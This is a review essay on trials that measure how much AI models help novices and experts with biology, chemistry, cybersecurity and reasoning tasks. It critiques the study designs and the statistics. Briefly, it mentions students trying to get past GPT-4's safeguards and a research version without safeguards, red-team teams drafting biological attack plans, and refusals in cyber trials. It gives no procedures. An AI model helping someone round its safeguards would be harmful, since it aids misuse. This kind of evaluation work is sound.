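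Rodriguez and colleagues say that the rate "could be as high as 41%", which is best read as a high estimate. It leaves out 31 people who chose the wrong DNA or the wrong method, and nobody knows how they would have done with the right ones. They might have succeeded less often at the bench, because the people who planned correctly were probably more careful or better informed.

Using the last attempt may also push the figure up. Someone might have made the right choice, failed through poor technique, wrongly blamed the choice and switched to another. Their last attempt would count as a planning failure, although technique had stopped them first. Other people may have found the right plan only near the end and had little time left to practise, which would push the figure down. With only 29 people, chance alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 59%.

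Even on the high estimate, lack of skill is still a serious obstacle, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. But these 17 are only about a quarter of the 65 people in the AI group who did not complete the task. Nearly half of the 65 failed because of their choice of DNA or method. Another 17 never requested materials, and may have dropped out, worked on other tasks or not known where to begin.

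These counts cover only the AI group, so they help explain why people with AI failed, but not why they did no better than people without it. Explaining that would require knowing how many control participants had a workable plan. The two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but that finding isn't enough to answer the question because it has the same weakness as the count of 56. If control participants made the wrong choice just as often, the models merely failed to help with planning. If control participants chose better, the models' mistakes made planning worse, which could have hidden some benefit in the lab work.

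The planning failures are also surprising because novices with AI did so well on Zhang and colleagues' DNA design task. There were very few of those novices, and they could program, which may have helped them get a model to check its own work. Participants in the Active Site trial also had four other tasks to do. Whatever the reason, models of the same generation seem to have been much more useful for one DNA problem on a computer than for another.

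Separating planning from technique properly would take a different design. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend splitting a procedure into segments so that people can attempt each one even if they failed the one before. In the cloning task, this would mean giving everyone the correct materials and method after the planning stage. The success rate at the bench would then include the people whose plans had failed.

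### Would newer models make a difference?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. In their example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA and the wrong method, while a 2026 model recommends the correct ones. They also found that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than the 2026 models did. This matters more for novices than for experts, because novices often don't know which details to include. The researchers expect that a new trial with more advanced models could show greater uplift.

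A rough calculation can estimate the effect of better planning advice alone. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. The success rate for the whole AI group would have been 32% instead of 16%. If the people who originally planned badly were only half as likely as the others to succeed at the bench, the total would have been about 18, or 24%.

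Such a gain would be substantial, but most of the group would still fail, and cloning was only one of the three core tasks. The calculation also assumes that better models would help only with planning. They might also give more useful help at the bench, or lead some of the 17 people who never requested materials to start. Giving the old questions to new models can't test any of this, because it shows only what advice the models would have given. A laboratory trial with 2026 models could test it, but the participants at Los Alamos and Active Site all used models from 2025 or earlier.

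The UK AI Security Institute has published more positive results from its work with novices. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) said that AI made novices almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recovering a virus as they were with the internet alone. It also reported that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

The first result concerns written plans, so it fits with the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tests. It also suggests that the planning failures in the Active Site trial were not typical of all planning tasks. But a person with a feasible protocol may still be unable to carry it out, as happened to 17 people in the cloning task. The second result is more directly about skill.

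Both results are hard to weigh because the institute published them in summary, without a full account of the participants, the tasks and the success rates in each group. Some secrecy is understandable for work on hazardous biology, but success rates would do little to help anyone misuse it. Hong and colleagues cite the institute's report among earlier laboratory studies that were very small, short or both. If that description is right, the institute's laboratory result doesn't contradict theirs, because some novices with AI can succeed at a hard task even if AI makes little difference to the average over eight weeks.

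### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Researchers disagree about how far a lack of tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Romero-Severson and colleagues count a lack of skill among the main barriers and call tacit knowledge "a kind of practical intelligence" that usually takes years to gain. Written methods leave out much of what experienced workers do without thinking, and a beginner can't ask about an omission they haven't noticed.

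The Active Site trial offers good evidence for this view. Participants had a stocked laboratory, unlimited attempts and as many instructional videos as they wanted, and half could also use some of the best models of the time. Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded at all three core tasks. Someone working in secret would also have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together, none of which the trial required.

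Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue the opposite in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written with several colleagues at SecureBio and drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. (Mak also worked on the reanalysis of the cloning task.) They argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for abilities that have little in common. It can mean judgement that experts could write down but usually don't, muscle memory, or a team's knowledge of how to work together. Knowing which of these categories an ability belongs to isn't enough to work out how long it takes to learn, or whether a person needs it to cause harm.

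Jia and colleagues therefore rank abilities by how hard they are to acquire. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to run a procedure in the right order and on time, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they object to treating all these skills as equally difficult because they believe the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic ones.

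US institutions awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering biological systems, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Training materials are easy to find, and many procedures still work despite a fair amount of error.

These examples show that basic skills don't require rare talent. They are weaker evidence about a person working alone, because students learn from teachers and classmates in laboratories where someone else has already got the equipment working. The learning times are also experts' estimates, and experts can forget how confusing a task was at first.

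The Active Site trial is a better test of the claim about basic skills, and its cell culture results support Jia and colleagues. More than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture without a teacher or AI, using only part of their 156 hours. The low success rate across all three core tasks doesn't refute the claim, because Jia and colleagues allow weeks to months for learning to run a procedure, and participants had the equivalent of about four full-time weeks for all their tasks.

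Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much time beginners have. Suppose a procedure has five steps, and a beginner has a 30% chance of getting each step right per attempt. The chance of completing the whole procedure is about 40% with five attempts at each step and about 87% with ten. A trial that stops after a few weeks would make the procedure look very hard for beginners, even though a determined person with a year to spare might complete it.

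This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent. In practice, a beginner who has misunderstood something may make the same mistake ten times, and more attempts won't help until they find out what is wrong. This is the strongest argument for a tacit knowledge barrier, because Jia and colleagues agree that learning to find unfamiliar faults takes years. A good AI adviser would also be most valuable for finding these faults, if it could take the place of an experienced colleague.

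Current models are still limited in a closely related ability, deciding what a laboratory project should do next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to make that decision. (LabBench is unrelated to the LAB-Bench that Zhang and colleagues used.) The researchers scored each answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The two best agents, which used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. A laboratory's decision isn't always the best, so some answers marked as wrong may have been reasonable.

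The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. Reilly and colleagues also found that one-sentence hints could bring out knowledge that the agents had not used. An experienced scientist might give such a hint without thinking about it, but a novice would probably not know that the model needed one.

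## Does AI help when reasoning or judgement is what is missing?

A novice who doesn't know that a model needs a hint may have all the facts and still be stuck. The trials that come closest to isolating this kind of gap use harmless tasks in business, education and data analysis, so applying their results to hazardous work is an inference, and a safer one for some findings than for others. The tendency to copy answers without understanding them probably exists in every field. Results about the quality of people's work may transfer less well, because a marketing plan that is 80% right is still decent, while an experiment with one wrong step may produce nothing.

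### Teaching people to reason

Many studies measure a trait such as reasoning and then check whether people who have more of it gain more from AI. But good reasoners often differ in other ways too, such as education or effort. The same problem applies to Active Site, which gave its participants a reasoning test. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* by teaching reasoning to only some of their participants. OpenAI, where some of the researchers worked, published the study in August 2026.

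The participants were 1,053 first-year students of economics, finance and management at a European university. Some played a short game that taught them causal reasoning, meaning how to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link should hold, and state what would show it to be wrong. The others answered the same questions without the explanations or feedback. Some students also had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for the main task, which made four groups: neither training nor ChatGPT (249 students), training only (256), ChatGPT only (197) and both (351).

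Participants wrote about 180 words advising the university on how to get alumni to notice and buy its branded merchandise. Master's students marked each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which group it came from. Separately, the researchers used GPT-5 to score how much causal reasoning each answer contained.

The table shows how far each group differed, in standard deviations, from the students who had neither. The last column shows how much the effect of having both exceeds the sum of the two separate effects.

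| Outcome | Training only | ChatGPT only | Both | Extra effect of combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' score | −0.13 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Explaining why a link holds | 0.55 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Stating what would show it to be wrong | 0.85 | 0.03 | 1.07 | 0.20 |
| Coherent chain of causes | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.08 | 0.48 |

ChatGPT alone raised the average score from 2.24 to 3.07. Training did not raise it. ChatGPT and training reinforced each other on all three measures of reasoning, but there is no good evidence that they did so on the score.

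Training in reasoning did not help with this task, which gave no credit for reasoning. The marking scheme rewarded a wide range of publicity channels and concrete sales tactics, and answers that discussed when a plan might fail tended to get lower marks. In 180 words, every sentence of caveats takes the place of another tactic. Bad logic would matter much more in a laboratory procedure, so the result does not show that reasoning is useless once people have a model.

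The reinforcement is also hard to interpret because GPT-5 scored the students' text, not their thinking. A trained student could have told ChatGPT to explain the mechanism and add the conditions for failure. Asirvatham and colleagues think students went on using the skill themselves, but they acknowledge that the design doesn't trace how students produced their answers. They also can't say whether students learned from ChatGPT or just got an answer from it. Even if trained students left the reasoning to ChatGPT, they had to know to ask for it, since ChatGPT alone added almost nothing on two of the three measures.

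The researchers assigned whole classes to each condition, with only 13 classes in total, but analysed groups of students within a class as if they were independent. A particular teacher or an unusually keen class could therefore account for some of the smaller differences. ChatGPT's effect on the score is probably too large to explain this way.

### Better reasoning or borrowed reasoning?

Another way to separate reasoning from knowledge is to give everyone the information they need. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Universidad Torcuato Di Tella, reports an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Each received an email from an imaginary boss with a report on a struggling business, such as a cafeteria, containing text, a chart and a table. Participants had to reply with a diagnosis and a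 solution, which took no specialist knowledge. About half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4.1.

The researchers compared people who had completed more than half of a degree or other post-school course with people who had not. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. AI raised the scores of the less educated by 1.242 standard deviations and those of the more educated by 0.834. This cut the gap by three quarters, to 0.139, which was not statistically significant. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. The true effects may be larger, since about 13% of the control group seem to have used AI against the rules.

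So AI can help a great deal even when nobody lacks the facts. This doesn't show that participants reasoned better, since most of those who used the assistant seem to have had it do the reasoning as well as the writing. The assistant already had the report, about two thirds of users asked it to draft the reply, and 64% pasted its text in full into their answer.

On a follow-up test without the assistant, however, less educated people who had worked with AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Among more educated people the difference was 0.071, which could easily be chance. Cruces and colleagues take these results as a sign that AI helped people genuinely engage with the problem.

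But the gain came from a single question, which asked for the root cause of the problem participants had just written about. Someone who remembered the assistant's answer would do better on that question without reasoning any better. Earlier access to AI made no difference on the two multiple-choice questions, one of which asked people to interpret the chart. The follow-up suggests that some people understood, or at least remembered, this diagnosis, but a new problem would have been a better test of their reasoning.

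These results seem to conflict with the long virology task in Zhang and colleagues' study, where participants also had the main source in front of them and AI made no difference. That trial was very small, so the difference may be due to chance. The tasks may also have differed in how hard they were for the models, which can only help people with reasoning they can do themselves. GPT-4.1 may have been able to diagnose a cafeteria's problems easily, while the virology design may have been near the limit of what 2025 models could do.

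### When copying is not enough

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues deliberately chose problems that ChatGPT could not solve alone. They tested consultants at Boston Consulting Group in spring 2024 on work that the firm would normally give to a data scientist. The three tasks were to clean and analyse data in Python, find errors in a statistical analysis, and build a model that predicted football results. Most of the consultants reported no coding experience. Each consultant attempted two of the tasks, with 90 minutes for each.

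The AI group had GPT-4 and a short training session on using it for technical problems. The control group had training on web resources such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. As an expert baseline, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the tasks without AI. An earlier draft, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, reports the gap between each group and the experts.

| Task | Control group: points below experts | AI group: points below experts |
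|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 |

These are large gains on problems where an unedited answer from the model would have been wrong. They don't show that the consultants supplied all the missing reasoning, though, because the scoring gave partial credit. On the coding task, the score was the share of ten steps that a person got right, so someone could score well by passing on code that was mostly correct. Only five people in the AI group and nobody in the control group got a perfect score, which is the more relevant measure for work where every step has to be right.

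The paper's draft stated that the AI group did just as well as data scientists on coding, because the confidence interval included the data scientists' average. The later version rejects the idea that the consultants performed as well as the experts. The later wording is better because failing to detect a difference does not show that two groups are equal.

Afterwards everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the AI group did no better than the control group. Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that helps people lift heavy loads but leaves them no stronger once it is off. The test was crude, with only five questions, one of which was the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses, so the consultants may have learned something it missed. But any learning was too small to show up in the scores, even though their work had clearly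 improved.

Several hours of using GPT-4 made the AI group worse at judging its limits. When shown four problems that the model could not solve, they rated its chances of solving them 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did.

### Performing better is different from learning

An uplift study measures what people can do while they have the model, which can differ from what they have learned and can still do without it. A person who keeps the model may never need to learn, so the consultants' uplift still counts even though they did poorly afterwards. Learning matters if the model refuses to help or is unavailable, and when the user has to catch the model's mistakes.

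AI can improve people's performance on a task while reducing how much they learn from it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial of about 1,000 high-school students in which Bastani and colleagues gave some of them GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Those students did 48% better than the others in practice but 17% worse in a later exam taken without GPT-4. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a GPT-4 tutor that guided students through problems largely prevented this harm to learning.

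*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found, in an experiment with 354 people, that those who had practised fractions with AI did worse and gave up more easily once they had to work alone. The AI would give them a solution if they typed just "answer?". Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) tested people on logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. Those who had asked for AI help also did worse after losing it, and their assisted scores overstated their ability.

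Not every study finds harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a 211-person experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

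Whether people ask for explanations or answers could explain much of the disagreement. This also fits the fractions research, where the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who wanted explanations may already have been keener to learn. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cautions that such results don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

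People may not notice when they have failed to learn. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that students who had practised with unrestricted access to a model did not recognise that their performance had fallen in the exam. Users who do not notice this have little reason to change how they use the model.

### Knowing what to ask

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) tested how well people learn with ChatGPT. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except language models. The students then took an exam with a page of their own notes. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%.

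Twenty people dropped out of the control group, which didn't have ChatGPT, and nine dropped out of the group that did. Anand and Idan think this biased the results in ChatGPT's favour, but it could have done the opposite if the least motivated students left, because those who remained would have made the control group look better than it was.

According to Anand and Idan, how much students gained from ChatGPT depended on their "AI Interaction Competence", meaning skill at writing clear prompts, checking the answers and refining the request. Grades and prior knowledge had no detectable effect on the gain. Students who started with little knowledge gained more than others only if they had this skill.

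That finding is plausible but shaky, because the paper is inconsistent about how the researchers measured the skill. According to its description of the entry survey, students rated their own skill, but according to the results section, the researchers inferred it from behaviour and never asked students to assess it. If students did rate themselves, the ratings may partly reflect confidence or enthusiasm.

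The researchers produced more useful evidence by giving some of the novices in the ChatGPT group a guide that listed the essential topics and the order in which to study them. These novices averaged 45% in the exam, compared with 38% for novices who had ChatGPT alone. Their scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 14 points instead of 22. Another group had to study for an extra hour a day and scored 37%, so more time with the model did not have the same effect.

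The guide told novices what to ask about next but didn't contain the answers, so its apparent benefit suggests that some of them had lacked a plan more than information. It also seemed to help most where students were poor at using AI. But neither result reached the usual 5% threshold, and the guide was one of three changes the researchers tried. If none of the three had any effect, the chance of at least one reaching the looser 10% level would be roughly a quarter.

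If the effect is real, it matters how much help a laboratory trial gives its participants. Instructions that break a project into a sensible sequence leave novices with less to plan. Even the Active Site trial gave a little of this help by dividing the work into tasks.

### Knowing when to defer

Once the model has answered, the user must decide whether to believe it. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) studied this decision in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that the person in each one was over 21. Some participants also saw an AI program's estimate for half of the photographs. The program was an image classifier, so participants had no prompts to write or explanations to read and only had to decide how far to trust it.

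The researchers measured ability as the share of photographs that people judged correctly without help. They also measured calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is 70% sure on average and right 70% of the time is well calibrated. Most participants were overconfident.

AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%. People whose ability was one standard deviation higher gained about 2.2 points less when calibration was equal, while those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more when ability was equal. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. The version published in *Management Science*, *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

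Less able people gain more from AI partly because they start from lower accuracy. If a program is right 80% of the time, copying it adds 20 percentage points for someone who is right 60% of the time and only 5 for someone who is right 75% of the time. Calibration affects whether people get that gain. The classifier was better than about 94% of participants, and they knew that it beat the average person, but 68% of the people using it did worse than if they had copied it every time. Overconfident people lost most when they overruled the classifier and it was right, while underconfident people lost most when they followed it and it was wrong.

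An invented example shows how much this decision can matter. Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly, whatever their difficulty, and a user working alone gets 95% of the easy half right and 50% of the hard half.

| What the user does | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never uses the model | 72.5% |
| Always copies the model | 75% |
| Copies it on the hard half only | 85% |
| Copies it on the easy half only | 62.5% |

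The same model can raise a user's score by 12.5 points or lower it by 10, depending on whether the user knows which questions they are likely to get wrong. This is a more demanding kind of self-knowledge than Caplin and colleagues' main measure captures. A user who got 72.5% of questions right and was 72.5% sure of every answer would be perfectly calibrated on average but unable to tell when to defer to the model.

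In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), who also worked on the original experiment, looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Less accurate radiologists tended to gain more from AI, and so did better-calibrated ones. The effects were small, since the radiologists were already right about 90% of the time and AI added only half a percentage point on average. These associations also don't show that improving someone's calibration would increase their gain. When Martin used a finer measure, which compares confidence with accuracy at each confidence level, the link with calibration was no longer statistically significant. The general idea that self-knowledge helps is therefore better supported than any particular measure of it.

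The people with the most to gain from advice may be the worst at judging when they need it. In the photograph experiment, less able participants also tended to judge themselves less accurately. Caplin and colleagues estimate that AI narrowed the spread of performance by 34%, and that it would have narrowed it by 61% if everyone had judged themselves accurately. The 61% figure is a projection from their statistical model, as nobody has yet trained participants to judge themselves accurately and repeated the experiment.

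Using AI may also make people worse at judging their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research in which people solved logic problems like those in the US law school entrance test. Using a language model improved their scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their results by about 4. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, but this pattern weakened or disappeared when people used AI. Someone who judges their own ability well when working alone may not do so when a model has written part of the answer.

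### What the user still has to supply

These experiments suggest why a user doesn't automatically benefit from a model's good reasoning. The user has to notice when an answer is wrong, work out what to ask next and decide when to trust the model over themselves. All three require some of the judgement the user was short of. The biology novices described earlier had trouble deciding when to trust the models. They often relied on them too little and were very confident in wrong answers.

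Wrong answers would probably be harder to notice in hazardous work. In the data science tasks, a participant could run code and see within seconds that it failed. In a laboratory, the result of a bad decision may appear days later, and a failure caused by poor technique can look the same as one caused by a poor plan. The participants in Active Site's cloning task who used the wrong DNA had no quick way to tell that their design was wrong.

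If the model in the example above were right 98% of the time, a user would do best to copy every answer and would need no judgement about which questions to hand over. A gap in the user's reasoning should therefore matter less as models improve, provided that the model can solve the problem from a written description and the user is willing to defer to it. The gap should matter for longer where the model depends on the user to report what happened, or where the model's own judgement is weak. The LabBench results showed that models' judgement is still weak when choosing the next experiment.

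## Do experienced users gain more than beginners?

Experienced users may gain more from a model because they can supply some of the judgement it lacks, but they also have less left to learn. Two common ways of expressing uplift can give opposite answers about who gains more, so it helps to define "more" before weighing these effects.

### Points and ratios can disagree

Suppose AI raises novices' success rate on a task from 5% to 15%, and experts' from 40% to 60%.

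| | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Experts | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Novices gain more as a ratio and experts gain more in points. Both statements are correct, but they suit different questions.

The difference in percentage points shows how many more people would succeed. If 1,000 novices and 100 experts attempted this task, AI would add 100 successful novices and 20 successful experts. The ratio shows how the mix of successful people would change. Novices would account for 50 of the 90 successes (56%) without AI and 150 of the 210 (71%) with it.

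A ratio is also easier to apply outside the trial. If only one novice in a thousand would succeed in real conditions, adding the trial's 10 percentage points to that rate would be absurd. Tripling the rate is possible, although the trial's ratio may not hold in those conditions.

The odds ratio can be used to check whether AI had a similar effect on people who started at different levels. An odds ratio of 3 would raise a success rate of 5% to about 14%, one of 50% to 75%, and one of 95% to about 98%. So even if AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same factor, people who start in the middle gain the most percentage points.

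Points and risk ratios can give different answers about which group gained more, but only when the group that starts higher gains more points. If the group that starts lower gains more points, it also has the larger risk ratio.

Many trials of dual-use tasks use graders' scores instead of success rates, which makes it harder to compare gains between beginners and experienced users. A rise from 2 to 3 out of 10 may be worth much less in practice than a rise from 8 to 9, or much more.

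### The first trials of written plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a RAND study in which teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. Unlike most red-teaming, the study had a control group. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two models from the summer of 2023. Most of these 12 teams were meant to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale.

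Teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 64% of the time if AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published team scores, runs from about −1.2 to 0.8 points. The experts rated none of the plans satisfactory.

RAND added three teams to one scenario to see whether prior knowledge affected how much AI helped. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. They scored 1.25 and 2.12, the lowest and third-lowest of all 15 teams. The third team knew language models very well but lacked experience in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest.

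Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up probably mattered more than access to AI. That is a reasonable reading of the scores, but it doesn't show who gained more from AI, because all three extra teams had a model and nobody knows how similar teams would have done without one. The team that scored 1.25 might have scored even lower without AI, or AI might have misled it and lowered its score.

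The winning team's score is also less impressive than it looks. Only four experts judged its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers found that the team owed its biology score mostly to careful reading of published papers, not to the model. The team had no biologists, but it apparently made up for some of its missing experience through hard work.

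OpenAI's 2024 study, described earlier, was better suited to the question because it had separate control groups for experts and students. The experts had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and the students had taken at least one university biology course. Experts gained more than students in both completeness (0.82 points against 0.41) and accuracy (0.88 against 0.25).

OpenAI gave experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while students had the standard version. One automated count found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. A second method found a smaller gap, with 28 affected responses among students and 17 among experts. Some students also spent much of their time trying to get past the safeguards. OpenAI chose different versions partly because the experts used chatbots much less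 than students did in daily life, but as a result nobody can separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the model.

The research version behaved differently in other ways too. In one example, it listed 18 items, while the standard version listed 10. That alone could have raised experts' completeness scores, because more detailed answers scored higher.

The difference between the two gains is also very uncertain. Experts gained 0.63 points more accuracy than students. If both gains had the same margin of error, the margin around the difference between them would be about 1.4 times as large. The evidence that experts gained more than students would then be only about half as strong as the evidence that experts gained at all, and even that was not statistically significant after OpenAI allowed for the number of comparisons it had made. (OpenAI notes that the result for total accuracy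 would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.)

The students weren't typical beginners either. Their median age was 25, and OpenAI found them more educated and experienced than it had expected. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it.

### Anthropic's trials with trained scientists

Anthropic has published more trials of this kind than most other developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, listed an uplift trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people, recruited through two contracting firms, had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

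Participants in Anthropic's later trials had much more training. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists had 16 working hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. Any one of these failures would make the procedure fail.

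| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. Their protocols had clearly fewer failures and higher rubric scores, but the model gave no uplift in the number of workable protocols, because nobody wrote a complete one and the best still had two critical failures.

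The group with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than the group with the older Opus 4.5, probably because of chance or different conditions. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its work over four days, while the Opus 4.6 group had three. Since two groups of ten can differ by one critical failure in favor of the older model, a gap of one or two failures between other groups is weak evidence about the models.

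The model working as an agent, with extra tools, did about as well as the biologists who used it, so a PhD in biology does not seem to have added much to what the model could do alone on this task. That would give less reason to expect experts to get better protocols from the model than novices, but the trial included no novices.

Anthropic keeps the scoring rubric private, which is understandable because a list of critical errors would also show people what to get right. Other omissions are harder to justify. The written account leaves out how people were assigned to groups, whether graders knew who had used AI, and how well graders agreed with each other, and the control group's results appear only in a chart. This information wouldn't help anyone carry out the procedure, but without it outsiders can't judge how much of the gap between groups came from the model.

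In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists tested Mythos Preview on weapons-related problems and rated its help. Several independently concluded that it "helps most where the user knows least". This would suggest that beginners gain more, but one of the experts pointed out that people may simply find it harder to notice the model's mistakes outside their own field, which could make its help look better than it is.

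Two months later, Anthropic reported nearly the opposite about chemistry. It wrote in the card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model did better on scientific tasks the more expertise users had and the more skilled they were at drawing out its abilities. Specialists who tested the model on chemical weapons rated its help at or near the level of a knowledgeable specialist. In an uplift trial, seven PhD chemists with the model and three with only the internet worked separately on a related problem. Those with the model generally rated its help as moderate.

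Anthropic calls these PhD chemists "non-expert" because they had no background in weapons. In OpenAI's study, people with comparable training in biology counted as experts. The chemists' lower ratings may show that specialists gain more than other scientists, but we can't use them to draw conclusions about beginners. The ratings also measure how helpful people thought the model was, which can differ from how much it improved their work. A specialist who knows what to ask may be pleased with an answer they could have found without AI.

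### Can a generalist with AI match a specialist?

The Mythos 5 card also includes a defensive exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage in knowledge.

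The conclusion that generalists gained more from AI than specialists did assumes that specialists would have done better without it. That is plausible, but the exercise could not test it because every team had the model. There were also only three teams of each kind, too few to show that the groups were equal, let alone that generalists were better. If both kinds of team were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places a fifth of the time.

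Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

The specialists' contribution was clearer in the second exercise, where they noticed small technical problems and steered the model towards alternatives. In one case, they recognised a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not mentioned. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, so both specialists and generalists may have gained a great deal.

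Anthropic's safety decisions rely heavily on these small exercises. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, points out that most of Anthropic's judgement about the model's biological and chemical risk depends on weaknesses people found while working with it.

### Cybersecurity trials

The largest trial to compare skill levels on a dual-use task is the RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three cybersecurity challenges, one on network operations, one on operating systems, and one on finding and exploiting software flaws. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI.

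The trial studied people less skilled than professional attackers. The researchers divided them into novices and "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The trial therefore compares beginners with moderately skilled people and doesn't cover experts.

On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 5 percentage points for technical participants and 18 points for novices. If fewer novices than technical participants would have completed it without AI, as one would expect, then AI also raised novices' rate by a larger ratio.

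Chance might explain the 13-point gap between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain, though. Most of the estimated effects on completing a whole challenge were not statistically significant at either skill level, and the gap is estimated less precisely than either gain alone. If the participants formed four equal groups of about 39 (novices and technical participants, with and without AI), and about half of each group completed the easiest challenge, the 95% confidence interval around the gap would run from about −18 to 44 points. Aguirre and colleagues rightly describe their evidence of a larger benefit for novices as limited.

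Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not statistically significant. AI may also have allowed some weaker novices to finish who would otherwise have failed. They probably took longer than the strongest novices, which would raise the average time with AI and hide part of the true speed-up.

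Almost nobody at either level completed the two harder challenges, with or without AI, so these challenges couldn't show which group gained more. Refusals may also have lowered the results. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

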